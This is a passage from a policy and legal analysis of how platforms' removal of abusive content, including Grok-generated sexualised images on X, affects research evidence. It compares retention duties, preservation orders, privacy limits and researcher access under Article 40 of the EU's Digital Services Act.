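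Better moderation makes this worse. If the platform starts removing 99% of the severe images, only 20 remain, and their share of public posts falls to 0.3%. A researcher comparing the two periods would see a tenfold drop and might conclude that people had stopped making such images, although they had made as many as before.

The late sample correctly shows what a visitor to the platform would find today, but it is the wrong measure of how often an AI tool produced abuse or how many people saw it before removal. The bias can also run the other way. A filter that catches nudity but misses threats would leave a collection with a larger share of threats than the original.

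Researchers have measured how quickly social media datasets shrink, mostly on Twitter (now X). In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) tried to download again all of the more than 147 million tweets in 30 collections gathered between 2012 and 2016. On average, about 80% were still available, though availability was as low as 65% for some four-year-old collections, according to the summary in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023). The 2023 paper also cites an estimate that 20% of tweets become unavailable within five years.

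Despite these losses, Zubiaga found that the text of the surviving tweets still largely represented the original collections. The tweets' metadata was less representative, partly because details such as a user's follower count keep changing. Losing a fifth of the tweets may hardly matter to someone studying how people talked about a football match.

One objection in the 2023 study is that Zubiaga's collections covered 30 hand-picked events, some of them uncontroversial, such as the Super Bowl, where few people would have broken Twitter's rules. People also sometimes delete posts to avoid investigation, according to the study. The Grok figures support the objection. About a fifth of ordinary Twitter posts disappeared over four or five years, while 71% of the images of likely children that CCDH found disappeared from public view in less than three weeks. The average rate of loss is therefore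 a poor guide to how long evidence of abuse will last.

### How deletion reaches researchers' own copies

Saving posts early may not preserve them for research, because platforms' terms can require researchers to delete what they have saved. Twitter's rules for developers long required anyone holding its data to delete a post once the user or the company had removed it. They also limited most sharing of large collections to the tweets' identification numbers. A second team that used those numbers to download the tweets again would get only the ones still available. Zubiaga used the same method to measure the losses.

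TikTok's 2023 terms for its research data service were more explicit, requiring researchers to refresh their data at least every 15 days and delete anything no longer available. In the example above, a researcher who had captured all 2,000 severe images would have to discard 1,800 of them at the first refresh after removal. Neither that researcher nor another team could then check a finding based on the full collection.

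Such clauses protect people's privacy. A teenager who deletes an embarrassing post should not have to worry that a university still has it, and a victim of a deepfake has an even stronger claim to deletion. But a clause that covers every removed post also covers material that the platform took down because its own product had made it, and the company benefits when researchers lose that material. The DSA's rules on researcher access now restrict such clauses.

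X has fought outside data collection in other ways. Musk sued CCDH in 2023, claiming that it had broken the law by collecting data that showed a rise in hate speech on the platform. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Conger and colleagues. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X actively blocked the group's efforts to find and flag non-consensual sexual images.

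Two widely used ways of collecting posts as they appeared have closed. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, including a programme that had let approved academics search its full archive of public tweets. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and watch them spread. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, is open to academic and non-profit researchers but not to most newsrooms.

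These tools could not recover removed posts, but they let people start collecting on the day a story broke, before the platform had removed much, without first negotiating a contract. In January 2026 the Times relied on Tweet Binder, a commercial analytics company, for its total of 4.4 million images. A well-funded newspaper can do that at short notice more easily than a doctoral student can. A three-month application for access would have been far too slow for the images in CCDH's sample, though it may be quick by university standards.

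### What the DSA Transparency Database keeps

Some information about a removed post remains public. Platforms must give the user an explanation, called a statement of reasons, and all but the smallest must also send a version of it to the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search. Truong and colleagues got their data on removal delays from this database.

A statement can include the date someone posted the content, the date of the platform's decision, the type of content and whether software detected it. It also gives the platform's grounds, either a law or its own rules. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, used these fields to look for unusual patterns in what platforms removed. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), an analysis of what records of decisions preserve, counted 35 attributes in the statement format and found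 that every published statement names the platform and records whether the platform automated the decision.

The database excludes the content itself and must exclude personal data. If X removed a Grok image, a researcher might learn the date and that X acted under its nudity rules. The researcher could not see whether the image showed a child or an adult, identify the account that requested it, or judge whether X was right to remove it.

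Still, statements could correct some of the bias in a late sample. In the example above, researchers could count the 200 severe images that remained public and use complete statements to count the 1,800 that the platform had removed. That would give them the total of 2,000 without anyone storing the images. But platforms would have to report every removal and describe its severity consistently, which they do not do.

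*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that platforms seldom fill in the optional fields that would give more detail. It also cites a finding that TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, without a matching difference in how fully the two platforms explained their actions. The statements alone don't show how much of that gap reflects worse behaviour on TikTok, stricter moderation or a different way of counting.

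Platforms' database entries also conflict with their own transparency reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes earlier findings that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but none in the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the two sources for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, and found relatively small differences for Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat but very large ones for Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn. Once the content is gone, outsiders cannot independently check which version is right.

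The database is therefore good evidence of what a platform reported doing and when. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm occurred, because it omits abusive content the platform never found, and removals can rise because there is more abuse or because the platform is putting more effort into removing it.

### Errors that incident databases cannot correct

Because incident databases rely on press reports, most entries on the Grok images are second-hand. The OECD's monitor uses AI to write its summaries. Its January entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes around 3 million images as non-consensual, although CCDH had not examined consent.

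In June, OECD's *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026) reported that Canada's commissioner had found that users created millions of non-consensual deepfakes, thousands of them involving children, but the commissioner had only cited other people's estimates. By December, less than a year after CCDH's estimate, Vergnolle was writing of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. CCDH's figure was a central estimate based on 101 images, with a margin of several thousand on either side, so the true number could be lower. Its category also included children in swimwear, and swimwear is not a legal test for CSAM.

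Anyone can correct these mistakes by reading the commissioner's report and CCDH's definition, because both documents survive. But if a critic argued that half of the 101 images showed adults, or a prosecutor argued that most were criminal, an editor of an incident database could not check the claim without the images.

Dead links cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. An archived copy can replace an article that a newspaper takes down, but when X removes a post containing an abusive image, a public archive cannot simply put the image back online. The figures for lost tweets can't be used to estimate how many links in these databases are dead, because news articles and social media posts disappear for different reasons. Researchers could measure the loss by testing the links in a random sample of entries and recording separately whether the article survives and whether anyone can still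 examine the material it describes.

Counting incidents also hides their size. The monitor has at least two entries for the Grok episode, one for the images and one for the Canadian findings, while the Westfield case has one entry in the AI Incident Database. Readers can learn that one of these episodes involved millions of images only from the estimates in the text, and researchers could make those estimates only because they collected the posts in time. Human-rights investigators had already learned to save material early because platforms had removed footage of wars.

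## What must platforms already keep after removal?

By mid-January 2026, 72 of the 101 Grok images in CCDH's sample that appeared to show children were no longer publicly visible. X may still have had to keep copies. US law requires a platform that reports CSAM to preserve the material for a year. On 8 January, the European Commission also ordered X to keep its Grok documents and data until the end of 2026.

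The US rule is a retention duty, a standing legal requirement to keep certain records for a set time. The Commission's instruction is a preservation order, in which an authority or court tells a company to keep specified existing records. A retention duty applies even if nobody outside the company knows about the harm yet, while a preservation order protects only records the company still has when it receives the order.

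### Standing duties to keep removed content

The EU's terrorist-content regulation gives platforms one hour to obey a removal order. Article 6 requires them to store the removed content for six months from removal, along with related data that would otherwise be lost with it, which can include the uploader's identity, log-in times and IP address.

The company may use the stored copy only for handling complaints and legal challenges to the removal, and for preventing, detecting, investigating and prosecuting terrorist offences. Keeping a copy for complaints and challenges makes a one-hour deadline easier to defend, because a mistaken removal can be reversed. When an authority in one EU country sends an order to a company based in another, the company's home authority can review the order within 72 hours. If the home authority finds that the order seriously breaches the regulation or fundamental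 rights, the company must restore the content immediately.

An authority or court can extend the six-month period only for a pending challenge to the removal. A prosecutor who needs more time has to obtain the material before the six months end or use another legal power to preserve it.

The duty also applies only after a removal order or after "specific measures", the steps a platform must take once an authority has found it to be exposed to terrorist content. Two final removal orders within a year can justify that finding. Europol and national authorities also flag content informally and let the company decide under its own rules whether to remove it. On a strict reading, a platform that removes a video after such a tip, or after its own filter finds it, may have no duty under Article 6 to keep it.

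US law sets a longer period for CSAM. A platform that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a completed report counts as a request to preserve its contents for one year. U.S. Congress' *REPORT Act* (2024) extended this period from 90 days, and the one-year period was still in the U.S. Code as of mid-2026. The platform may keep the material longer, but only to help combat online child exploitation.

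Companies can choose what to include in a report, so a duty to keep only the report's contents could preserve very little. The law therefore also requires them to keep other reasonably accessible files that "may provide context or additional information about the reported material or person". When the same company runs the AI tool and the platform, those files could plausibly include the prompt and the original photograph.

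The company must store everything securely and limit staff access. It may share the reported information only with law enforcement and NCMEC, or as needed to respond to legal process. The police can share information with a defendant under strict conditions, but the law has no provision for sharing it with researchers.

These protections depend on the company making a report. The company must report apparent CSAM once it has actual knowledge of it, but has no duty to search for it. A large platform that deliberately fails to report can face a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The same section of the code sets no separate fine for failing to preserve the material.

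India's duty is the broadest of the three. Rule 3(1)(g) of the Government of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) covers content that a platform removes after an official order or a user's complaint, and prohibited content it removes voluntarily. The platform must preserve the content and "associated records" for 180 days without damaging their value as evidence. Amendments in force since 20 February 2026 clarified that the rules' references to information used for unlawful acts include AI-generated material, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026).

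The 180-day rule applies "for investigation purposes", and a court or an authorised government agency can require a longer period. The rule doesn't define an investigation, list who may see the material or require particular security measures. In its comments on proposed changes to the rules, the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, objected that companies would have to hold data without an explicit duty to secure it throughout the retention period.

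Those draft changes, published on 30 March 2026, would make 180 days a minimum where other laws require longer storage, according to the law firm JSA (2026). On 22 August, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the ministry might bring another part of the draft into force separately. It is unclear from public reports whether the retention change has taken effect.

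### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves out

The U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require platforms to preserve an intimate image after removing it. The Act sets no retention period for the image, the uploader's account details or the victim's request.

The act doesn't explicitly require deletion either. It requires platforms to "remove" the image but doesn't define the word, so a company has to decide whether hiding the image from users is enough. One clause protects companies from liability for good-faith "disabling of access to, or removal of" material. A cautious lawyer could argue that Congress regarded these as different actions, and that the 48-hour duty, which mentions only removal, requires the company to erase the file.

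The act is better read as allowing a platform to keep a secured copy. A victim's request concerns an image "published on the covered platform", and a file in a closed evidence store is no longer published. The act also exempts good-faith disclosures to police, or as part of a legal proceeding, from the crime of publishing an intimate image. Those exemptions would be little use if every company had to destroy its copy first. Still, a company that keeps a copy has to pay to secure it and answer for any leak, and it would run no risk under the act's removal section by deleting everything.

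In the invented case of the classmate's fake nude, whether the platform must keep the picture could depend on how it classifies it. If the platform concludes that the picture is apparent CSAM, it must report the picture and keep it for a year. If it concludes that the picture is an intimate image of a minor that doesn't meet the legal definition of CSAM, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires the platform to remove it but not to keep it. If the victim were a 25-year-old woman, the platform would normally have no duty to keep the picture, although the act makes publishing such an image of her a federal crime.

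Similarly, the DSA has no general rule that platforms must store removed posts for a fixed time. But platforms must reverse mistaken removals when users appeal, which gives them a practical reason to keep the files. This protects evidence less well than a retention duty would, particularly when an uploader never appeals because he knows the image was abusive.

### Preservation letters and orders

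Where platforms have no standing duty to keep material, police can ask them to preserve it. In the United States, police can do this without a judge's approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider that receives a preservation request from a government body must keep records and other evidence already in its possession for 90 days. A renewed request extends this by another 90 days.

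A preservation letter doesn't entitle investigators to read what the company saves. They generally need a warrant for the contents of recent messages, while a subpoena can be enough for basic account details such as a name, address or assigned network address. In the invented example, a police officer could send a letter on Tuesday afternoon, soon after the platform removed the image, and then apply for a warrant. The girl's mother couldn't send a letter with the same legal force because only government bodies can use the law, so her quickest route is to persuade the police to send one.

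These letters have drawn criticism because they are easy to send. In *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that investigators regularly have providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts in case the contents prove useful later. It also reports that investigators often take much longer than 90 days to get a warrant, if they get one at all. The ACLU considers the copying a seizure under the US Constitution and argues that police acting without a warrant need both probable cause and a reasonable likelihood that someone will destroy the evidence.

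That objection is strongest when a letter freezes a person's whole account. A letter covering only one removed post, its upload record and the uploader's details would intrude much less. The risk of loss is also easy to show when a company routinely erases removed files. But the statute doesn't require requests to be that narrow.

Article 16 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires each member country to give its authorities a way to get "specified computer data" preserved quickly, especially when the data is vulnerable to loss or alteration. If a country does this by ordering someone to preserve data, the order can last as long as necessary, up to 90 days, to give authorities time to seek disclosure. The country may allow renewals. The article places the duty on governments, so it binds platforms only through the national laws that implement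 it.

Police and prosecutors in the EU gained a more direct tool on 18 August 2026, when the e-Evidence Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), began to apply in every member state except Denmark. It covers criminal proceedings and the enforcement of prison sentences that follow them. A European Preservation Order makes a company keep evidence for up to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to *E-Evidence Regulation*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A separate production order makes a company hand over evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

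An authority in one EU country can send either order directly to a company's contact point in another, without the slower process of asking that country's government for help. But Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* explains that the orders apply only to data the company has stored when an authority issues one. If a platform erases a deepfake 30 days after removing it, a French prosecutor who learns of it on day 40 can't get it from that platform.

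On the new system's first day, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other EU countries.

### The Commission's order to X

Regulators can issue preservation orders too. On 8 January 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier announced the order for X to retain all Grok documents. It extended an order from the previous year about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* dates the earlier order to January 2025. That order covered documents about X's recommender system, which selects posts for users' feeds, after claims that the system had amplified far-right content during German elections.

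The extended order covers all internal documents and data relating to Grok. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* reports that the Commission issued it using its DSA powers over very large platforms. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* called the order preventive. Regnier summarised the Commission's message to the company as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them".

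The formal investigation followed on 26 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the questions the Commission will examine, including whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report beforehand. Emails and design documents could be better evidence on these questions than the images, because they might show what X's staff expected and when they learned of the abuse.

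The DSA requires very large platforms to keep the documents supporting their risk assessments for at least three years. But Vergnolle found that none of X's annual reports had assessed Grok, so X may have had few such documents to keep. A preservation order can fill that gap because it also covers records a company made for other reasons.

The order came eight days after requests for Grok images surged, and eleven days after the date on which X and xAI said they had begun removing abusive content. It could not recover anything X had already permanently erased. The phrase "documents and data" is broad enough to include prompts and generated images, but the public descriptions don't specify whether X must keep a copy of every picture it removes. They also don't mention access for victims or researchers.

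The order expires on 31 December 2026. As of early December, public reports did not show whether the Commission had extended it or what investigators had learned from the saved records. The US duty will end at about the same time for some of the images, because X must keep anything it reported to the CyberTipline in early January 2026 only until early January 2027. After that, unless an authority extends the order, companies could lawfully delete some of the best evidence of the episode.

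### How data-protection law limits storage

A platform that kept every removed post indefinitely would probably break EU law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for a specified purpose. This principle, called storage limitation, sets no fixed time limit. It covers a deepfake of a recognisable person as well as a real photograph, because both relate to that person.

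Article 17 of the GDPR also gives people the right to ask a company to erase their data when, for example, the company no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. The victim of a deepfake can use this right to have the image deleted, but the person who uploaded the image can also use it to request the erasure of account records that would identify him.

The right to erasure has exceptions, and three of them matter most here:

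| Reason to keep the data | When it applies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | EU or national law requires the company to keep it | Ends when the obligation does |
| Legal claims | The data is necessary to bring, pursue or defend a claim | A remote chance of a lawsuit is a weak reason to store everything |
| Research or public-interest archiving | Erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it | Requires safeguards, such as removing names where possible |

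Under the legal-obligation exception, an uploader can't make a platform erase a video that Article 6 of the terrorist-content regulation requires it to keep for six months. After that, the platform needs another reason to refuse.

The other two exceptions protect evidence only weakly. They let a company refuse an erasure request, but they don't require it to keep anything. If the boy in the invented example asks the platform to delete his account, the company could cite a possible claim by the girl and keep his details. It could also grant his request, which would be less work. The research exception doesn't give outside academics a right to see the platform's files, and a company that keeps removed content for research still needs a lawful basis for storing it.

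Article 18 of the GDPR may suit victims better, because it lets a person ask a company to restrict the use of her data instead of erasing it. She can do this when the company has processed the data unlawfully and she opposes erasure, or when the company no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim. The company may then store the data but can use it only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest.

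This comes close to what the girl needs, because her classmates could no longer open the picture but a court could still obtain it. But she or someone acting for her has to know about the right and use it before the company deletes the file. Someone in distress who finds a form marked "remove my image" is unlikely to ask the company to keep the file.

India has the same conflict between storage and privacy. Its 2023 data-protection act requires companies to delete personal data once it has served the purpose they collected it for. JSA advises platforms to rely on the act's legal-obligation exception when they refuse erasure requests during the retention period. DSCI objected that the draft rules gave companies no clearly defined lawful basis for keeping data beyond 180 days, when they would most need such an exception.

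### Who may use the saved copy

The table includes the removal deadlines described above. *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (Outlook India, 2026) gives the same two figures for India. The table is current as of early December 2026, subject to the uncertainty noted above about India's draft and the Grok order.

| Rule | Removal deadline | What the company must keep, and for how long | Permitted users or uses |
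|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist-content regulation | One hour after an order | Removed content and related data, six months | Complaints and legal challenges; action against terrorist offences |
| US law on reported CSAM | None in the reporting law | Contents of the report and related files, one year | Law enforcement, NCMEC and responses to legal process |
| India's IT rules | Two hours for sensitive content; three after a valid direction | Removed content and associated records, 180 days | "Investigation purposes" |
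| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours after a valid request | Nothing | None specified |
| DSA | No fixed time | No general duty to keep removed posts | None specified for retained posts |
| US preservation letter | None | Existing records, 90 days plus 90 on renewal | Government bodies, with the required legal process |
| Budapest Convention, Article 16 | None | Specified data, up to 90 days, renewable | National authorities seeking disclosure |
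| EU preservation order | None | Stored data, up to 60 days plus a possible 30 | Authorities in criminal proceedings |
| Commission's Grok order | None | Grok documents and data, until the end of 2026 | The Commission |

Laws can require platforms to remove content quickly and still keep the evidence. Platforms must store removed content for six months under the EU's one-hour rule and for 180 days under India's two-hour rule. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours and does not require them to keep anything. A platform that can carry out a removal order and store the file securely within an hour would have trouble arguing that 48 hours is too short to do both.

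Most of these rules exist to help the state investigate, which is why terrorist content and CSAM have the most detailed retention duties, and why police, but not victims, can send a preservation letter. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the exception, because Congress created a crime without requiring platforms to keep the evidence of it.

None of the rules names researchers as permitted users of the preserved material. The EU's terrorist-content regulation and the US law on CSAM effectively exclude them by limiting what the material can be used for or who can receive it. India's rule uses the vaguer phrase "investigation purposes", but mentions only courts and authorised government agencies. Researchers can get some figures under the EU regulation, because platforms that act under it must publish how many items they removed and how many they restored after complaints.

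A police evidence file would be a poor research sample because it would contain only what a company had found or an officer had asked for. But the retention periods also affect researchers who have another legal route to platform data, because they can't get files the platform has already deleted.

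## Can researchers see removed content under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to request data from large platforms, including removed posts. But a platform can hand over only what it still has, and Article 40 does not require it to keep anything for future research. Regulators had received almost 50 applications for non-public data by May 2026 but had approved none by mid-September.

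Researchers can request data under Article 40 only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An undressing app or deepfake forum with fewer users is not covered, however much abuse it enables. X is designated, so researchers can request data about the images Grok posted there. It is less clear whether they can request data about images from Grok's separate app and website.

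The research must also address a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence or harm to minors. A study of sexual deepfakes should therefore qualify, but a victim who wants proof for a lawsuit needs another legal route.

### Access to public data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers public data. Researchers apply directly to the platform, which decides whether the application meets the legal conditions. According to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. They don't have to belong to a university, so non-profit groups can apply.

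The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act data access under Digital Services Act* describes this as access to data "available on the interfaces" of the services. Removed posts no longer appear there, so data collected this way exclude them and have the same survivorship bias as any late sample.

A team that already has access when an incident begins can save posts before the platform removes them, because platforms must supply public data in real time where that is technically possible. A team that applies after the incident will often be too late. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) report in *Open Sesame?* that researchers waited an average of 69 days for a decision from X, 32 from TikTok and 13 from YouTube, though these averages come from only 17, 13 and three applications respectively. Most of the images of likely children in CCDH's Grok sample were gone within three weeks,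 so even a much shorter wait at X would have been too long.

Platforms have approved many applications for public data, but their approval rates have varied. Klinger and colleagues cite figures that companies disclosed under an EU code of conduct on disinformation. TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%.

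The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German research project, collects reports from applicants. By July 2026 it had tracked 46 applications, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, and X had rejected 11 of 23. Because the platforms made these decisions, the 20 approvals apparently concern public data, and they do not show that anyone has obtained removed posts.

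These figures are too small and selective to give reliable rates. Bruns (2026) reports in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* that two of the project's researchers said in March that X rejected about three quarters of applications. In the July figures, the share was 48%. Pending applications may explain some of the difference. The two researchers also said that platforms had rejected some applications for reasons the DSA does not allow.

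Approval doesn't guarantee complete data either. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) found that what researchers receive differs from what users see, and that platforms choose which historical records to include. If old posts are missing, a researcher therefore can't tell whether the platform removed them, users deleted them or the research tool left them out.

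The Commission has fined one company, X, for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The €120 million fine, issued in December 2025, also covered X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive, so only part of it was for obstructing researchers. On 15 July 2026 the Commission said it had approved X's plan to comply with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Better access to public posts would help teams save content early, but it would not give them posts X had already removed.

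### How a request for non-public data works

Paragraph 4 of Article 40 covers data that platforms do not publish. In each EU country, the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA, decides who gets access. It can approve a person as a vetted researcher, who may then receive specified data for one project. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* sets out the detailed procedure. The European Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October that year.

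**Application.** The researcher applies through the Commission's online portal and files a separate application for each platform. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

1. belong to a research organisation;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who funds the project;
4. show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
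5. justify the data and the time period they ask for;
6. study systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do to reduce them;
7. commit to publishing the results free of charge.

A civil-society group can count as a research organisation if it carries out scientific research in support of its public-interest mission.

A researcher applying for vetted access can file with the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The home coordinator can give an initial opinion, but the coordinator in the platform's country decides. In September 2025, that country was Ireland for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to approve or reject the application, but can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.

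If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request, which is a formal demand to give the researcher specified data. The request sets the start and end dates for access and the security conditions. The coordinator also publishes a summary on the portal, so the public can see what kind of data the researcher will receive.

**Amendment request.** The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing the data would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. It must also propose an alternative, such as different data or a safer way to provide them. The coordinator has 15 days to decide.

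**Mediation.** A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision has five working days to ask for mediation. The coordinator can decline. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the platform's request to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 working days. The platform pays for it. If the two sides don't reach an agreement, the coordinator's decision stands.

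The platform provides the data and the documents needed to understand them, such as codebooks and logs of changes. Once access begins, the platform must tell the coordinator within three working days.

A platform therefore cannot simply refuse a reasoned request, but it can challenge the request in court. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish process, advises that a platform may need to appeal quickly under Irish broadcasting law if it thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all. Under the mediation rules, either side can also go to court at any time.

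### Which removed content can researchers request?

The strongest support for requesting removed content is Recital 13 of the delegated regulation, which includes "archives or repositories documenting moderated content, including accounts" among its examples of data that researchers can request. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but does not create a duty by itself.

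A researcher could read the phrase as covering the removed posts, while a platform could reply that an archive "documenting" moderated content contains only records about the posts, such as dates and reasons for removal. The researcher has the better argument because the list only gives examples. Coimisiún na Meán, which will decide many of these cases, advises that applicants can request any type of data if they meet the legal conditions.

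Platforms may still try to offer researchers less. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the DSA never defines "data", and argues that companies use this gap to treat data as predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated figures. A platform that took this position could give researchers the number of nude images it removed each week but withhold the images.

For some studies, a table with the date, severity and reason for each removal would be enough. It would let a researcher correct for missing posts without exposing anyone's picture. But the researcher would have to accept the platform's labels. To check them, the researcher would need to examine at least a sample of the images.

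Article 15(3) of the delegated regulation bars platforms from imposing rules on how researchers store, refresh or delete data they have already received if those rules could hinder the research, unless the reasoned request contains them. A condition like TikTok's 2023 rule on discarding removed posts would therefore need the coordinator's approval.

The delegated regulation covers only non-public data under Article 40(4), so the ban in its Article 15(3) does not protect a team that collects public posts through a platform's ordinary research tool. The ban also applies only to the researcher's copy, so the platform can still delete its own.

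A platform can answer a reasoned request by stating that it does not have access to the data. Recital 21 gives the "non-existence of the requested data" and technical barriers such as encryption as examples of possible justifications. Article 12 requires the coordinator to check whether the platform has properly supported its claim and whether the lack of access is permanent or temporary.

With this check, the coordinator would be able to catch a claim that was false or based on inconvenience. If a platform had moved the removed images to backup storage, for example, the coordinator could conclude that the lack of access was temporary. But if the platform erased them on its normal schedule before the request arrived, the coordinator cannot order it to produce them. The platform would still have to propose an alternative, perhaps its record of removal decisions.

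Neither Article 40 nor the delegated regulation requires a platform to keep data in case a researcher later asks for them. An application does not require the platform to preserve the data either. The platform receives no formal notice of the request until the coordinator sends it, which may be 80 working days after the researcher applied.

It is less clear whether the platform must keep the posts once it has received a request for them. Recital 30 states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation for the processing of personal data needed to provide access. That gives the platform a reason under EU privacy law to hold the requested posts beyond their normal deletion date. A platform that let them expire while disputing the request could also be accused of frustrating the researcher's right. But the delegated regulation does not explicitly forbid this.

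When researchers apply for data, they may not know whether removed posts still exist. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the delegated regulation requires only a description of the data, their structure and their metadata, not how long the data are stored. Klinger and colleagues found that only a few platforms offered meaningful catalogues, and cited Meta's as a poor example.

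The catalogues should include data about the risks that platforms identify in their annual assessments. X's catalogue could therefore omit data about Grok, which X never assessed in its reports. Researchers can still request data that a catalogue omits, but they have to guess what data X has and describe it precisely enough to justify the request.

Researchers can reduce the risk of deletion by asking for future data. A reasoned request sets a start and end date, and nothing in the delegated regulation appears to prevent a researcher from asking for posts as the platform removes them over the following year. Once access began, the researcher could receive each post before the platform erased it. This could work for a continuing problem such as sexual deepfakes, but the researcher would miss a sudden episode that happened before access began.

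### A contested request can outlast the evidence

The time limits in the procedure add up to about 233 calendar days, counting five working days as one calendar week and ignoring public holidays.

| Step | Time limit | Calendar days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator vets the application | 80 working days | 112 | 112 |
| Platform requests an amendment | 15 days | 15 | 127 |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 15 | 142 |
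| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 7 | 149 |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 28 | 177 |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days | 56 | 233 |

India's 180-day retention rule shows how a fixed period could be too short. If a platform removed an image on the day a researcher applied and kept a copy for exactly 180 days, the copy would expire on the third day of mediation, more than seven weeks before mediation ended.

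How many removed images a researcher can see depends largely on whether the platform objects. If it accepts the reasoned request and provides access immediately, the researcher gets the data after 112 days. With 180-day retention, this would include images removed up to 68 days before the application. If the platform asks for an amendment but not mediation, that falls to 38 days. If mediation takes the full time, every image removed before the application will have expired, along with those removed in the first 53 days after it. A platform could therefore benefit from delay even if it loses the dispute, unless it has to hold the data in the meantime.

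The process can take longer than the total of 233 days, because the coordinator can extend the vetting period and either side can go to court. The total also excludes the weeks or months a research team needs to prepare an application. But many requests should be faster. The coordinator can refuse mediation, which would cut the total to about five months.

Suppose a researcher had applied for data on the Grok images on 15 January 2026, the day CCDH rechecked its images of likely children. Vetting would have ended in early May, and a fully contested request would have lasted until about 5 September. Under a 180-day rule, an image removed on 15 January would have expired on 14 July, after vetting ended but before a fully contested request did.

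X may still have had the images in September because of the Commission's preservation order. If the order covers them, X could not lawfully have deleted them and then told the coordinator that they no longer existed. But the order came from a separate investigation, and an application filed after about 12 May 2026 could still be in dispute when the order expires on 31 December.

### No approvals by mid-September 2026

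Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to test the new procedure. Their team wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably provide, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

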